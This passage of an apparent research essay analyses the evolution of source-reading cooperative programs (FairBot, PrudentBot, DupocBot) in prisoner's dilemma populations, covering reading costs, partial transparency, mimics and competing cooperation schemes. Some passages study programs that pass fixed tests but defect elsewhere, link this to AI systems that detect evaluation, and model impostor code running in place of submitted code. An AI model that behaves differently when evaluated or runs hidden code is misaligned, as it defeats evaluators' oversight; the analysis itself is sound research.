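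Binmore and Samuelson compare two machines' payoffs in a population that already contains a few mutants, and consider complexity only if those payoffs are equal. A simpler machine that does badly against other mutants therefore cannot invade. In the standard definition, mutants are so rare that any saving in complexity matters more than how a machine does against them, so a simpler machine that ties with the residents can invade.

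In the three-type game, FairBot's lead is d − k, so it is ahead only when the share of defectors, d, exceeds the cost of reading, k. Binmore and Samuelson's comparison therefore suits a population in which defectors are rare but the cost of reading is far smaller than their share. Volij's suits one in which defectors are so rare that even a small cost outweighs the protection from reading. FairBot fails under both definitions when CooperateBot is the only mutant, because the two tie in every match and CooperateBot is simpler.

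In *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, Schlag (1993) avoided choosing between definitions by studying the replicator equation directly, with a fixed cost per state. He looked for sets of populations that resist every small mutation and include at least one population with a single type, and found only permanent defection. Other machines have "toothless" look-alikes, which behave the same way among the residents but do not punish deviations. These have as many states as the original, so they enter by drift, as CooperateBot did when reading was free. Permanent defection becomes easier to invade as the cost shrinks and players become more patient, because an unforgiving cooperator called Grim Trigger can take over from an ever smaller share of the population, just as FairBot's barrier of k/2 shrinks with k.

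### How long a finite population cooperates

To see how much cooperation survives in a finite population, we add the reading cost to the earlier Markov chain for 100 programs and leave its other settings unchanged. With k = 0.1, the relevant fixation probabilities are as follows.

| Resident | Newcomer | Free reading | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | CooperateBot | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| CooperateBot | FairBot | 0.010 | 0.000005 |
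| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| DefectBot | FairBot | 0.102 | 0.052 |

A single FairBot among DefectBots is still five times as likely to take over as a neutral newcomer, even though DefectBot is evolutionarily stable in an infinite population. Selection favors FairBot once there are about six copies, and it can reach that number by chance. The cost of reading hurts FairBot mostly by making an established FairBot population easier to replace. Such a population now lasts until about 21 newcomers have appeared, compared with 200 without the cost. A DefectBot population lasts until 38 have appeared, compared with 20.

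| k | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 1.83 |
| 0.01 | 84% | 2% | 14% | 1.72 |
| 0.03 | 71% | 3% | 26% | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 5% | 61% | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0.05 |

A cost of 0.1 is only a twentieth of what a FairBot gains from mutual cooperation, but it lowers the average payoff by 1.09. Nearly all of this loss comes from the extra time the population spends defecting.

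Reading costs also reverse the effect of population size. When reading is free, larger populations spend more of their time at FairBot. With k = 0.1, a population of 20 spends 54% of its time there, a population of 100 spends 34%, and a population of 1,000 spends 1.5%. In the population of 1,000, the barrier is about 50 programs, and a new FairBot has a 0.14% chance of taking over. Volij found a similar result for automata with a limited number of states. In his model, players choose the best reply to a sample of recent play, and the machine that always defects is the only stochastically stable one.

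A lower cost can offset the effect of a larger population. With k = 0.01, a population of 10,000 spends 36% of its time at FairBot and 63% at DefectBot, which is close to the result for 100 programs with k = 0.1. In large populations, the cost has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/√N to keep defection equally common. A researcher who finds that a reading cost is harmless in a small simulated population should therefore repeat the run with a larger one.

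### PrudentBot pays for two checks

If each test subtracts k points from a program's score, PrudentBot, which runs two tests, loses k more points than FairBot, which runs one. But PrudentBot gains one extra point from each CooperateBot it meets. If CooperateBot's share of the population is c, PrudentBot's average lead over FairBot is c − k. That lead disappears when c falls to k, so PrudentBot cannot push CooperateBot's share below k.

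In a population of PrudentBots, FairBot now has an advantage of k because it skips the second test. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBot has the same advantage because it also skips the first. Selection now favors both steps from PrudentBot to FairBot to CooperateBot, which previously depended on drift.

PrudentBot still helps, because it can invade once CooperateBots become common. Without defectors, the three types have a rest point where the CooperateBot share c equals k and the PrudentBot share is k/3. For k = 0.1, this is 10% CooperateBot, 3.3% PrudentBot and 86.7% FairBot. The population circles this point in loops that at first widen by about a quarter each time, much more slowly than in the game with DefectBot. If the loops grow wide enough, CooperateBots can again become common enough for DefectBots to invade.

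In the Markov chain with k = 0.1, adding the unlimited PrudentBot at a cost of 0.2 reduces the time the population spends at DefectBot from 61% to 29%. The population then spends 42% of its time at FairBot and 26% at PrudentBot. Adding a second version of FairBot instead reduces the time at DefectBot only to 44%, so PrudentBot helps by exploiting CooperateBots as well as by being another program that reads source code. The benefit is sensitive to the cost of PrudentBot's second test, and it may not exist for a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length.

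### Reading only some of the time

A reader could save money by inspecting only some opponents. Suppose a program reads with probability r and otherwise cooperates without looking. It earns 2 − rk against its own copies, and a DefectBot earns 3(1 − r) against it. DefectBots cannot invade if

r > 1/(3 − k).

With k = 0.1, the limit is 34.5%, so a program that reads half of its opponents is safe from rare defectors, and reading lowers its payoff by an average of only 0.05 per match.

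But when there are no defectors, a mutant that reads slightly less often does slightly better, so selection keeps lowering r until it reaches the limit. If the whole population falls below it, DefectBot does better whatever its share of the population and takes over. Programs that still read more often could stop the invasion, because reading is worthwhile once the share of defectors exceeds k, but selection has been removing those programs.

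Occasional reading also makes cooperation harder to restart. Among DefectBots, a program that reads with probability r grows only when its share exceeds

(1 − r + rk)/(2r).

For k = 0.1, this is 5% if the program always reads and 55% if it reads half the time. So the program that reads half the time is far worse at creating a cooperative population, although it takes less computation to run in one.

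Oesterheld's simulating FairBot, which cooperates without simulating its opponent with probability ε, is already an occasional reader with r = 1 − ε. Raising ε reduces computation especially sharply here because simulations nest. When two copies meet, each starts a chain of 19 simulations on average if ε is 0.05, but only one if ε is 0.5. A very small ε protects the program from defectors but requires a lot of computation when it mostly meets its own copies.

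Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In their example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses everything. For $7,000, she can run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company makes the AI defect with a probability of 7%, and Alice simulates it five times out of six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. In another, the company usually makes the AI defect, and Alice neither simulates it nor gives it her savings.

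Alice's rate of simulation stays the same over a wide range of simulation costs, because it has to leave the company indifferent between cooperation and defection, and the company does not bear those costs. The company's rate of defection changes instead. The rest point of the three-type game has the same structure, with FairBot's share at one third whatever the cost of reading and DefectBot's share equal to k. Kovařík and colleagues prove that a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides in games where lack of trust is the only obstacle. They do not examine whether selection would lead a population to that equilibrium, and in the three-type game selection leads away from the corresponding mix.

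Their result does not extend to the prisoner's dilemma either, because they assume that a player who has run a simulation then chooses the most profitable action, which in that game is always defection. FairBot can use what it reads only because its code commits it to rewarding a cooperator. They also give an example in which simulation hurts both sides. Two people would profit from a joint business whose earnings are protected by a password, but if one can simulate the other's choice of password and steal the money, the other will not join.

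### Choosing partners

Cooperation fares better when players can use what they learn to choose whom they deal with. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that a conscience can leave its owner better off if other people can recognize it, for example because the owner blushes when lying. In Frank's model, as described in a Japanese review by 鵜野 (2021), *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, honest people can enter a joint venture or choose a safer arrangement that needs no trust. If everyone can see without cost who is honest, honest people pair up and drive out the dishonest. If the signs are free to observe but unreliable, each type grows when it is rare, so both survive.

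Costly scrutiny also lets some defectors survive. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's argument, concludes that the share of defectors rises with the cost of detecting them. Using the payoffs here, suppose honest players can give up k to find an honest partner, leaving them with 2 − k. If they trust a random partner instead, they earn 3h − 1 on average, where h is the share of honest players. Trusting blindly is better when h is above 1 − k/3, and defectors can then find victims and become more common. When h is below that level, honest players scrutinize their partners, so defectors meet only each other and earn 0. The population therefore settles at a defector share of k/3, or 3.3% for k = 0.1.

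FairBot does much worse when reading lowers its payoff by the same amount, because it has to play whomever it meets. It also takes that loss even when there are hardly any defectors. Frank's honest players stop inspecting others when defectors are that rare and start again when defectors return, so cooperators that inspect less can't replace them.

This calculation has no entry barrier only because an honest player incurs the cost k once per partnership. If it incurred k for every candidate, finding an honest partner would cost k/h on average. The search would then be worthwhile only if h exceeded k/2, which is the same as FairBot's barrier.

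In Harris's *Preferences and Cooperation* (2018), players are matched at random. They can give up some of their payoff to improve their chance of learning whether an opponent is a reciprocator, who values mutual cooperation for its own sake, or a materialist, who doesn't. Reciprocators do this only when their share of the population is in an intermediate range. If they are rare, they probably won't meet another reciprocator, and if they are common, they can safely cooperate without checking.

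Harris's main result is that lowering the cost of information may not help reciprocators spread when they are rare. If mutual cooperation brings only a modest benefit, or if reciprocators value it very strongly, they cannot grow from a small share however low the cost is. They value cooperation more than its effect on their reproductive success justifies, so they accept too high a cost to find it. In these cases a higher cost can even help, because it stops them from acquiring information while they are still too rare to benefit from it overall. Similarly, FairBot loses by reading when its share is below k/2. It could avoid this loss by defecting without reading until it became more common, but it would then need another way to reach k/2.

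Costs can have a milder effect when cooperators also punish. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), reciprocators who punish defectors can coexist with them in a stable mix. If following conditional rules has a small cost, the reciprocators' stable share falls, and the share they need to establish themselves rises. At a high enough cost, the two shares become equal and the stable mix disappears.

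### Sharing the cost across games and matches

A reader's cost may look smaller if its code is useful in many situations. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* compares players who always take a fixed action with players who work out the best response to each opponent. The second kind can also value the other player's payoff, positively (altruism) or negatively (spite). In a single game, if working out a response has any cost, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to always play the Nash equilibrium action of the original game, which is defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

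They also considered a "secret handshake", in which mutants imitate the residents when playing against them but cooperate with each other, as FairBot does in a population of DefectBots. The handshake would let mutants invade any inefficient population if there were no costs, but with costs it fails because rare mutants cannot match the residents' payoff.

The result can change when players face several games. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalized players for each different fixed action they used, and gave responsive players a single small penalty. They simulated populations of ten players with two games, one where each player's effort helped the other and one where it harmed the other. When the penalty per action was high enough, the responsive players usually took over. They became altruistic or spiteful depending on the games, and when 90% of the games were harmful, the outcome was nearly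 the worst possible for the group.

This argument applies to the cost of writing or storing a program, since FairBot can use the same search in many games. Reusing the search does not reduce the cost of running it in every match. DefectBot also needs few instructions if defection is the selfish choice in every game it plays.

A reader can reduce its running cost by caching its verdict on each text and looking it up when it meets another copy. If it meets each text M times on average, its cost per match falls from k to k/M plus the cost of the lookup. With k = 0.1, M = 10 and a negligible lookup cost, the cost falls to 0.01, and a population of 100 spends 84% of its time at FairBot, up from 34%. Caching saves almost nothing if nearly every opponent has a new text. Small edits are enough to cause this unless the reader can tell, with little computation, that two texts behave alike.

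A program could also come with a proof of its own behavior. Its author would find the proof once, and readers would only have to check it, which takes much less time. Alternatively, a shared certifier could read each program once and publish the verdict. Both methods assume that the certified code is the code that runs.

The effect of shared certification depends on who pays for it. Suppose a certifier charges 0.01 per match. If only the programs that use its verdicts pay, CooperateBot still has an advantage of 0.01 when no defectors are present, and DefectBot is still evolutionarily stable. If every program pays the fee, all payoffs fall equally and selection works as if reading were free. CooperateBot can then spread only by drift, and FairBot no longer faces an entry barrier.

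## Allowing for code that is partly hidden or faked

The programs discussed so far could read their opponent's entire source code and trust that this code would run. A program with less information, such as a label, a test score or a record of past behavior, may mistakenly defect against a cooperator or cooperate with a defector.

### Gauthier's condition for imperfect visibility

Gauthier allowed for both mistakes in his defense of the constrained maximizer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains his terms. A player is transparent if others can see their intentions completely. People are at least "translucent", since others can often predict what they will do. Firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they sometimes have to deliberate in public.

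Suppose a share x of the population consists of conditional cooperators and the rest are DefectBots. Two conditional cooperators recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. A conditional cooperator mistakes a DefectBot for one of its own kind, and cooperates with it, with probability q. In all other cases both players defect. The average payoffs are

- conditional cooperator: 2xp − (1 − x)q
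- DefectBot: 3xq.

The conditional cooperator does better if

p/q > 1 + 1/(2x).

Take p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a ratio of 4. If half the population cooperates conditionally, the ratio has to exceed 2 for conditional cooperators to do better than DefectBots, and they earn 0.7 points while DefectBots earn 0.3. If only a tenth does, the ratio has to exceed 6, and conditional cooperators earn −0.02 while DefectBots earn 0.06. The two types earn the same when conditional cooperators make up one sixth of the population.

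In general, conditional cooperators grow only if their share exceeds q/(2(p − q)). Any chance of trusting a defector (q > 0) therefore prevents a very small group of them from growing, as a reading cost does, and makes DefectBot evolutionarily stable. The simulating FairBot is the special case with p = 1 and q = ε. Once conditional cooperators make up nearly the whole population, a ratio p/q above 1.5 is enough to keep DefectBots out.

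Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, pointed out that conditional cooperators can exploit each other by accident, which Gauthier had left out. If each recognizes the other independently with probability 0.8, both cooperate in only 64% of their matches, and one cooperates alone in another 32%. With the payoffs used here, this doesn't change the average, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3. Each player still averages (3 − 1) × 0.8 = 1.6, and the condition holds with p as each player's own recognition rate.

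Franssen also objected that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, not for rational actors who all choose their dispositions. This is a serious problem for a theory of rational choice, but it matters much less in an evolutionary model, where all the players are rule-followers.

Recognition failures also help keep naive cooperators out. If conditional cooperators recognize a CooperateBot with the same probability p as they recognize each other, it earns 3p − 1 among them, while they earn 2p. The conditional cooperators are ahead by 1 − p because they sometimes defect by mistake and avoid the loss from cooperating. But a program that always defects and is recognized equally often would earn 3p, more than either.

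### Secret handshakes and their mimics

Robson (1989), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, studied the secret handshake described earlier, in which mutants recognize one another by a signal. Among DefectBots, these mutants do as well as a rare FairBot. But sending the signal doesn't lower the sender's payoff or constrain what the sender does next, so a mimic can send it and defect.

| | DefectBot | Handshaker | Mimic |
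|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handshaker | 0 | 2 | -1 |
| Mimic | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The mimic's payoff lead over the handshaker equals the share of the population that sends the signal. Once the DefectBots have gone, everyone sends the signal and the lead is a full point. Under the replicator equation, mimics then grow from 1% to half the population in under five time units. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* concludes that handshakers can reach mutual cooperation only temporarily in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but suggests that cooperation eventually becomes inevitable in the repeated game, where players can punish a mimic in later rounds.

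Handshakers with a new signal can invade a population of mimics, so the process can start again. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that as mutations become very rare, populations cooperate half the time on average. The journal version states only that they cooperate a positive fraction of the time. In simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. Raising the gain from mutual cooperation or lowering the gain from defecting alone generally increased cooperation, though raising the gain from defection sometimes increased it too.

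In the Markov chain used earlier, with 100 programs and selection intensity 1, a mimic takes over from handshakers with probability 0.643, just as DefectBot does from CooperateBots, but a new handshaker takes over from mimics with probability only 0.102. If the two arrive equally often, the population cooperates about 14% of the time, compared with half the time if both always succeeded. With FairBot in place of the handshaker, and CooperateBot also in the library, it cooperated 91% of the time.

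### Why a reader of the running code can stop a mimic

A mimic defects, so FairBot finds no proof that it will cooperate, whatever comments, names or signals its author copies into the code. CliqueBot stops the mimic in the same way it stops the green-beard cheats described earlier. Both defenses work because they examine the code that determines the mimic's action. A label is separate from the action, so a mutation can change one without the other.

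*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* similarly argues that transparency in people and animals cannot be explained by the evolution of physical traits that signal behavior. That would count against Frank's blushing liars, unless faking the trait harms the faker more than it helps. In the game above, a mimic gains one point by faking in a population of signalers, so the signal has to lower a mimic's score by over one point more than it lowers a handshaker's.

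The paper also argues that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent. In the encyclopedia's example, one player copies the other's action while the other does the opposite of the first player's, so no pair of actions satisfies both rules. Proof-based programs avoid the contradiction because each takes a default action when its search for a proof fails. Reading an opponent's code therefore does not guarantee that a program can predict everything about it.

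Duclaux and colleagues proved a general version of the point about labels. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it submits and whatever signal it receives, it could switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action it likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could substitute a defector that looks the same to the opponent. The opponent would still cooperate, so the player who switched would get 3 instead of 2.

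The theorem also covers testing. If an evaluator runs a program on a fixed set of test cases, a different program can pass all the same tests and defect everywhere else. Tests deter this only if the program cannot tell them from real matches. Duclaux and colleagues connect this concern with AI systems that notice when someone is evaluating them.

### The partial-transparency experiments

A signal may narrow down who the opponent is without identifying it exactly. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case with the eight-program library described earlier. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives a belief, which assigns a probability to each of the eight programs. It works out what it would do against each candidate, adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Modifying DupocBot in this way makes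 it exploitable, because the total can reach the threshold even when its actual opponent is a program it would not cooperate with.

The belief gives more weight to programs that resemble the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways:

- Behavioral signals count the opponents in the library against which two programs act differently.
- Syntactic signals count the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree (a diagram of its code's structure) into the other's, relative to the size of the larger tree.

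The researchers put the two on one scale by defining transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that one draw from the belief removes on average. At 0, all eight candidates are equally likely, and at 1, the opponent's identity is certain. For each of 101 levels of transparency and several levels of caution, they listed the equilibria and ran the replicator equation from random starting mixes. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

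| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioral signals and a caution of 0.8, every population ended in defection at a transparency of 0.47 and reached full cooperation at 0.48. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout, but no simulated population ended in it once full cooperation was possible.

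Calculating the beliefs shows why the jump occurs. At a caution of 0.5 and a behavioral transparency of 0.14, a DupocBot that meets its own copy is given a belief that assigns about 31% probability to DupocBot, 14% to TitForTatBot and 5% to CooperateBot. It would cooperate with all three, and their combined probability is just over one half, so it cooperates. With slightly less transparency, the total falls below one half and DupocBots defect against each other. Every match between the same two programs produces the same belief, so the change happens in all their matches at once.

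At a caution of 0.8, the threshold depends on a different pair. At 0.48, TitForTatBots cooperate with their copies, although DupocBots still defect against theirs. Below 0.48, a DupocBot defects against TitForTatBots and earns 3. At 0.48, its belief about them passes 0.8, so it cooperates and earns 2, and a population of TitForTatBots becomes an equilibrium. So the cooperation that appears at a threshold need not come from the program that sustained it under full transparency.

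Below the thresholds, populations cycle among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot in three narrow ranges of transparency, which occur only with behavioral signals: 0.03 when caution is 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 when it is 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 when it is 0.9. About a fifth of matches in these ranges end in mutual cooperation. Slightly more transparency brings back complete defection, so cooperation does not always rise with transparency.

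The single thresholds also depend on the assumption that DupocBot fails to find its proofs about DBot and EBot. If it does find them, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher caution levels, some ranges of low transparency also have cooperative equilibria, with gaps above them that have none.

Programs receive the whole belief rather than one draw from it, and whenever transparency is above zero, the actual opponent is the most likely candidate. A program that always treated the most likely candidate as its opponent would therefore be right every time, even at a transparency of 0.01. The thresholds measure how concentrated the belief must be for this particular caution rule to work, and a better rule might need far less concentration. Because the beliefs never favor the wrong opponent and no program in the library is designed to resemble another, the experiments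 do not test Gauthier's random mistakes or Robson's mimics.

### Cooperating with similar programs

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program observes only a single number for how different the other program is from itself. The main example adds 1 to each of the payoffs used here. Each program consists only of a threshold, and it cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than its threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each program.

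If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and get 2. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so the player cooperates in 80% of matches and its opponent in 90%. The player earns 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, less than before. Lowering the threshold further reduces its payoff further, because the opponent's cooperation is worth three times what the player gains by defecting.

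Two programs with the same threshold between 0 and 1 are also in equilibrium, and a player that changes its threshold lowers its own payoff. A population that shares such a threshold is therefore evolutionarily stable among threshold programs. This solves the problem of drift but creates the same problem that CliqueBot has. A population with a threshold of 0.5 cooperates only half the time, yet a rare newcomer with a threshold of 1 gets a payoff of −0.5 in it and dies out.

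How much programs cooperate also depends on the noise. With bell-shaped noise, programs in equilibrium can cooperate with their copies at most about 95% of the time if cooperating gives the opponent 3 points, as it does here. If it gave only 2 points, the limit would be 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that a suitable measure of difference can support every outcome that gives each player more than the opponent can force on it, even if the measure only takes the values 0 and 1. This is nearly the same range of outcomes as Tennenholtz found for full access to code, but the proof uses a measure that is 0 only if both players submit the intended programs. Such a measure detects any departure from those programs, just as reading the code exactly would. In the threshold example, too, a player cannot defect more without changing the threshold that the signal measures. If a program could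 report a threshold of 1 and defect regardless, it would earn 3.

### Programs that learn

Learning programs may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating and defecting were complex functions. The networks took turns improving their responses to each other. In all 26 runs from random starting points, they failed to cooperate. A network gains from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does so.

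In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage but soon became less cooperative, and 26 of the runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, on a scale where mutual defection gives −5 and mutual cooperation −1.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) gave learners much better information. Each could predict how its opponent would act towards it, but had to act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. The payoffs were those used here, multiplied by 10, with 10 then added. The learners adjusted how often they made predictions and how they responded to them, so they could have become simulating FairBots.

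Simple learners, which adjust towards a higher payoff as if their opponent would stay the same, ended up always defecting. When Hutter started them close to FairBot, they cooperated at first but began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that occasionally acts at random, FairBot may respond to a predicted defection by defecting, setting off further retaliation. Unconditional cooperation avoids this and earns slightly more. Each learner therefore relied less on predictions, which gave the other less reason to reward cooperation. CooperateBot spread among FairBots by drift when reading was free, but here even a little noise gives it an advantage.

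Learners that accounted for how their own changes would affect the opponent's next adjustment did reach cooperation. They averaged about 29 points, close to the 30 for full mutual cooperation, and cooperation also lasted when Hutter started them near FairBot. Transparency alone was therefore not enough to produce cooperation. The replicator equation, like the simple learners, has no foresight, so the success of the more sophisticated learners does not show that cooperation would survive selection.

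### What an evaluator should vary

A test should vary the two error rates separately, because Gauthier's condition depends on their ratio, p/q, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. It also matters whether errors are random. Suppose readers recognize every cooperator but mistakenly trust 1% of defectors. If each defector has a 1% chance of being trusted in each match, an established population of readers is safe, and readers can invade a population of DefectBots starting from a share of about 0.5%. But if readers always trust the same 1% of defector variants, those variants earn 3 among readers and take over. A test should therefore include programs written to exploit the signal, and let successful ones produce new variants.

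The evaluator should also change what the signal measures, since past behavior, for instance, has different effects from code. Heller and Mohlin (2015) studied players who have limited information about a partner's past actions. They found that defection was evolutionarily stable regardless of how much players could observe or how noisy their behavior was, and that the stability of cooperation depended on the type of prisoner's dilemma.

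A similarity score may be a poor predictor of whether two models will make the same choice in a game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) scored language models' similarity from their answers to ten benchmarks and showed them only the score before they played. The scores were all high, from 62% to 99%. Two models can answer benchmark questions similarly and still differ in whether they defect, so an evaluator should check how well the score predicts cooperation in the game.

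Finally, even a perfect reading of submitted code doesn't show how a player will act if other code can run in its place. A player could submit FairBot's code and run DefectBot. Suppose readers can check the running code in a fraction v of matches and otherwise trust the submitted code. The impostor then earns 3(1 − v) among FairBots, so checking more than a third of matches keeps it out. Restoring cooperation after impostors have taken over is harder, because FairBots then need to make up more than (1 − v)/(2v) of the population. That threshold is 50% if they can check half their matches and 5.6% if they can check nine tenths.

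## Testing rival cooperation schemes against each other

A population can contain several programs that are designed to cooperate but use different methods. These programs spread as a single group if they cooperate with one another, but hinder one another's spread if they defect. A researcher can tell which will happen with two programs, A and B, from just four entries of the payoff table.

| Payoffs | Result | Example |
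|---|---|---|
| u(A, A) = u(B, A) and u(B, B) = u(A, B) | They merge, and only differences in cost matter | Two FairBots with different code |
| u(A, A) > u(B, A) and u(B, B) > u(A, B) | They compete, and early numbers decide the winner | Two versions of CliqueBot |
| u(A, A) > u(B, A) and u(A, B) > u(B, B) | A takes over from any share | DupocBot (A) and CupodBot (B) |
| u(B, A) > u(A, A) and u(A, B) > u(B, B) | They settle into a lasting mix | DBot and CupodBot |

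### Designs that merge

Programs that judge an opponent by what it will do, rather than by how its code is written, can cooperate with programs of quite different designs. Oesterheld proved this for DupocBot, CIMCIC, the simulating FairBot and, under one condition, PrudentBot. The result is for versions with no limit on proof length.

A program that searches for proofs can cooperate with one that runs its opponent, as DupocBot does with the simulating FairBot. Let Q be the sentence "the simulating FairBot cooperates with DupocBot".

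1. If Q has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the simulating FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's action.
3. Together, these steps show that if Q has a proof, Q is true. The formal system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves Q.

DupocBot therefore finds a proof and cooperates, and the simulating FairBot copies that move. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because it looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and this follows directly from the fact that the simulating FairBot copies its opponent.

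PrudentBot's second test requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot. The simulating FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it fails the test if PrudentBot requires defection with certainty. Oesterheld's generalized PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defect with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with the simulating FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. When ε = 0.05, for example, PrudentBot cooperates if it requires a 95% probability of defection but defects if it requires 99%.

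Two cooperation schemes may fail to merge even if their programs judge opponents by behavior. For example, DupocBot exploits CupodBot, although both search for proofs about their opponent's action. The symmetry argument that Duclaux and colleagues used for this pair applies to every program in their framework. If two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped throughout, they always take opposite actions when they meet.

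Practical limits can also prevent cooperation between designs that would cooperate in theory. If ε is 0.05, the simulating FairBot has to run DupocBot's entire proof search in 95% of their matches. It may exceed a time limit against DupocBot even if it finishes in time against its own copies. Researchers should therefore test each pair under the limits that will apply, and include an edited copy and an independently written version of each program.

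When two schemes cooperate with each other and with themselves but lose different amounts of payoff per match, the one that loses less grows relative to the other at a constant rate, whatever its share of the population. If A loses 0.05 per match and B loses 0.20, A's payoff is always 0.15 higher, and A needs about 31 time units to grow from 1% to half the population.

### Two schemes that compete

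Now suppose that A and B have the same costs but cooperate only with their own copies. If A's share is x, the average payoffs are

- A: 2x − 0.05
- B: 2(1 − x) − 0.20.

A earns more than B when 4x > 1.85, where x is A's share of the population, so A spreads once its share exceeds 0.4625. Below that, B spreads, even though a population of As would earn 1.95 and a population of Bs only 1.80. A's lower cost reduces the threshold from one half by less than four percentage points, so which scheme spreads depends far more on their initial shares than on the difference in cost.

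Both schemes earn less while they compete. At the threshold, each earns 0.875, less than half of what either would earn alone. But the contest ends quickly. Starting from 47%, A reaches 99% in about six time units. A simulation that starts with equal shares will therefore end with a different winner from one that starts with 45% A, and both will soon look settled. Researchers comparing two competing schemes should report the threshold along with the starting shares.

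### Several schemes and a mix with FairBot

With more than two schemes, let a and b be the shares of A and B in the *whole* population. A earns more than B whenever

a − b > (0.05 − 0.20)/2 = −0.075.

A can therefore do better than B even when its share of the population is up to 7.5 percentage points smaller. This margin matters little when the two make up the whole population, but a lot when both are rare. In a population of 5% A, 8% B and 87% DefectBot, A earns 0.05, B earns −0.04 and DefectBot earns 0, so A grows and B dies out. Without the DefectBots, A would be 38% of the population at the same ratio of A to B, and B would win.

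If all schemes have the same cost, the most common one wins, however small its share. But splitting cooperators into many schemes can also help DefectBot. With a reading cost of 0.1, each scheme faces the same 5% entry barrier as FairBot. In a population of 25 equally common schemes, each has only a 4% share, so DefectBot can invade even if every program cooperates with its own copies.

Programs that merge count as one scheme in this comparison. Suppose a population consists of 40% CliqueBot, 35% DupocBot and 25% CIMCIC, and the last two merge. Ranking the programs individually by their share of the population would put CliqueBot first, but it earns only 0.8 before costs, while the other two earn 1.2 each. They would still be ahead if CliqueBot's cost were 0.05 and theirs were 0.20 each.

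The groups can also overlap, because A may cooperate with B and B with C without A cooperating with C. The original PrudentBot, which requires certain defection against DefectBot, competes with the simulating FairBot, but both cooperate with the unlimited proof-based FairBot. Take ε = 0.05, no reading costs, and shares of p for PrudentBot, g for the simulating FairBot and f for the proof-based FairBot. Their payoffs are

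- PrudentBot: 2(p + f) + 0.15g
- simulating FairBot: 2(g + f) − 0.05p
- proof-based FairBot: 2.

The proof-based FairBot gains from the conflict between the other two programs because it is the only one that cooperates with everybody. If it starts at 10% of the population and its rivals at 45% each, then under the replicator equation, the population settles at about 69% proof-based FairBot, 31% PrudentBot and no simulating FairBot. This ends the conflict and raises the average payoff from 1.21 to 2.

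No such go-between exists for two CliqueBots, because a third program can't get either of them to cooperate. FairBot is simply another competitor.

### Counting mutations

Selection alone keeps a population at whichever of A or B wins first. But if mutations continue, enough could eventually occur together to carry the population across the threshold. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that accounting for these rare events greatly reduces the number of equilibria that can persist in the long run.

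In a simple version of the model, all programs switch each generation to the scheme that earned more on average. Each program then has a small probability ε of switching to the other scheme by mistake. The following steps find the stochastically stable state.

1. Set ε to zero and find the states where the population stays put. Here these are all A and all B.
2. For each state, count the fewest simultaneous mutants that would make the other scheme more profitable.
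3. Compare the counts. A move that needs m mutants has a probability roughly proportional to εᵐ, so as ε shrinks, the state that needs more mutants to leave takes up nearly all the time.

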